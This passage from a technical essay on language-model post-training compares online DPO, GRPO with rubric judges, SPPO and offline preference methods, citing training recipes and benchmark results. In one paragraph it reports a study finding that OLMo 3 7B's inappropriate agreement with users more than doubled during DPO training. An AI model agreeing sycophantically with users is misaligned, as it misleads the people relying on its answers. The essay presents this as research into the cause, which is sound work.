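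The most recent example is Beam, which Reflection released in November 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate alignment model trained with SFT and then GRPO. Its rewards came from program checks, judges with rubrics for each task, and reward models calibrated to human verdicts. The final Beam model then learned from the alignment model and a second model trained for coding and other agent tasks.

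These recipes variously use offline pairs, iterative rounds and AI judges inside reinforcement learning, but none describes a stage of OAIF-style online DPO, SPIN or SPPO. The sample is small and consists of open models, and the biggest closed developers may work differently. Zhao and colleagues' survey of post-training also finds that strong systems increasingly combine offline and on-policy stages.

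### GRPO with a judge is close to online DPO

The main idea of online preference training survives in pipelines that don't use the DPO loss. GRPO samples $K$ answers to a prompt, and a judge or program gives each a reward $R_i$. The answer's advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

and the update changes each answer's log-probability in proportion to it. Suppose there are only two answers. The winner's advantage is then some positive constant and the loser's is its negative, however close the rewards were. Leaving aside the KL penalty and adjustments for length, the update points in the direction

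$$\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$$

which is also the direction of an online DPO update when the policy equals its reference model. If both answers get the same reward, neither method learns anything from the pair.

The resemblance extends to SPPO. If a pairwise judge compares all $K$ answers and each answer's reward is its win rate within the group, the mean reward is one half. If the advantage isn't divided by the standard deviation, it equals $\hat P(y_i)-\tfrac12$, the same quantity that sets SPPO's targets. Both methods therefore push an answer up or down depending on whether its win rate is above or below one half. They differ in how they keep the policy close to earlier versions and in which sampled answers they use.

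In current pipelines, the judge often uses a rubric written by another model. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives a model a question and a reference answer and prompts it to write weighted criteria in four categories: essential, important, optional and pitfalls to avoid. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) uses a rubric written once per prompt, which the judge applies to every new answer. Like OAIF's judging prompt, a rubric lets developers change what they reward without collecting new human labels.

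The loss has become almost interchangeable in this work. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* uses the same judge for DPO and GRPO. For DPO, the judge scores eight of the policy's own answers twice each, and the best is paired with the worst if the gap between their scores is wide enough. For GRPO, the judge scores every answer during training. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) also offers a choice between DPO and GRPO. Rezaei and colleagues still compare pairs of policy versions, but they use the comparison to produce new criteria instead of a training pair.

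Beam's developers also describe how GRPO spreads habits in terms close to the multiplicative-weights update. If a behaviour occurs in a share $\pi$ of answers and its reward is $g$ standard deviations higher than that of the alternatives, its log-odds $L$ change at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2c\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $c$ is a constant of the training recipe. In the exact multiplicative-weights update, the growth in log-odds depends only on the advantage. Here it also depends on how common the behaviour already is, because the policy has to produce it before the judge can reward it. A habit found in 1% of answers grows about 25 times more slowly than an equally rewarded one found in half of them. With $c$ fitted on one run, a related formula for rewards predicted gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. The developers used such forecasts to suppress habits like unnecessary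 formatting before they spread.

Combining judges with program checks also protects skills that a judge does not assess. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, online DPO on instructions alone lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on instructions and mathematics in the same batches gave 57.3%. It also scored 57.1 on Arena-Hard, compared with 50.4 for instructions alone.

### Did cost and instability keep online DPO rare?

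In *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, Song (2026) names high computing costs and instability as the main drawbacks of training a policy on its own answers. Both drawbacks are real, but neither explains why developers who can afford online training rarely report using online DPO.

Beam's reinforcement learning produced more than 100 million attempts in four weeks on about 10,500 processors, or about 150,000 an hour. At that rate, the 512,000 answers of the OAIF run would take three and a half hours, even though many of Beam's attempts were long agent tasks. Cost is a better explanation for small teams. Many of them can afford eight processors for a few hours, but they may not be able to afford a large judge and the software to coordinate everything.

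Methods other than online DPO can be unstable too. Stale answers harm GRPO more than DPO, LlamaRL's runs needed corrections, and offline DPO on fixed pairs initially damaged Instella-MoE. Developers adopted GRPO anyway and worked around its problems.

A likelier explanation is that checkable tasks changed what developers needed. Training on mathematics and coding rewards requires reinforcement learning on fresh answers, so developers built systems to generate them. With those systems in place, a judge can supply rewards for open-ended tasks in the same run, and a separate online DPO stage adds little. Lanchantin and colleagues' results support this explanation, since online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, but it remains an inference because none of the developers gives it as the reason. Online DPO is still useful in research. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses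 it to train policies of various sizes because the paper's judges output verdicts on pairs, which DPO can use directly.

### The case for offline training

Developers pay for an offline dataset's answers and verdicts once, then can try as many losses and learning rates as they like on identical data. Other groups can repeat the work, as Instella-MoE's developers did with OLMo 3's pairs. An online run is harder to reproduce because its data depend on random sampling, every earlier update and a judge that a company may later withdraw. It also has more parts that can fail, whereas offline DPO needs little more than ordinary fine-tuning software.

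Fixed data also make it easier to find the cause of a fault. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that OLMo 3 7B's tendency to agree inappropriately with users more than doubled during the DPO stage and persisted through reinforcement learning. Because the dataset was fixed, the researchers could retrain the model on chosen parts of exactly the same data. They found that the pairs from a large and a small Qwen model caused more of the problem than those GPT had judged. The content of the harmful pairs was neutral, so reading them might not have revealed the cause.

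Newer losses may also narrow the gap in quality. *Humanline* makes two changes to DPO, GRPO and a related method. Every few updates, it replaces the reference model with the policy from just before the latest update, and it ignores tokens whose probability differs from the reference model's by more than a factor of about 4.5. Liu and colleagues motivate this with prospect theory, an account of how people misjudge probabilities, but the method doesn't require language models to misjudge them in the same way.

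They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the UltraFeedback prompts. The same reward model labelled the offline answers, which came from other models, and the policy's own fresh answers, so the labeller was equally strong in both cases. The ordinary online versions had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as those of the offline versions. With the two changes, offline training matched online training, and for GRPO it did so in less than a sixth of the time. Most of the gain came from the moving reference, which suggests that a fixed reference model causes part of the usual gap. The reference here lags one step behind the policy, whereas in BPO it equals the policy at every update. Liu and colleagues found that removing the lag made results worse.

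In mathematics, the changes let Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct match fully online GRPO's 59.3% on Math500 while generating answers 64 times less often. In these experiments, updating the reference model at every training step made training collapse, but updating it every 12 to 24 steps worked.

The result depends on suitable data. Training on the quarter of answers least likely under the starting model, those with an average token probability below about 70%, gave clearly worse results. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that answers help most when the policy could plausibly have generated them. A dataset that suits one model may therefore not suit the next.

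Other offline losses address different faults. Some methods in Song's survey give more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to write, as Nguyen and colleagues do. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that DPO, IPO and similar losses share a limitation. Suppose the reference model is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others. Under their assumptions, any such loss that improves the policy on the second group must make it worse on the first, because it pulls the policy away from the reference model everywhere. Their alternative, EXPO, avoids this and had higher win rates than DPO-based methods on real preference data. However, a better offline loss doesn't necessarily close the gap with online training, and online DPO has the same limitation whenever it uses the same loss.
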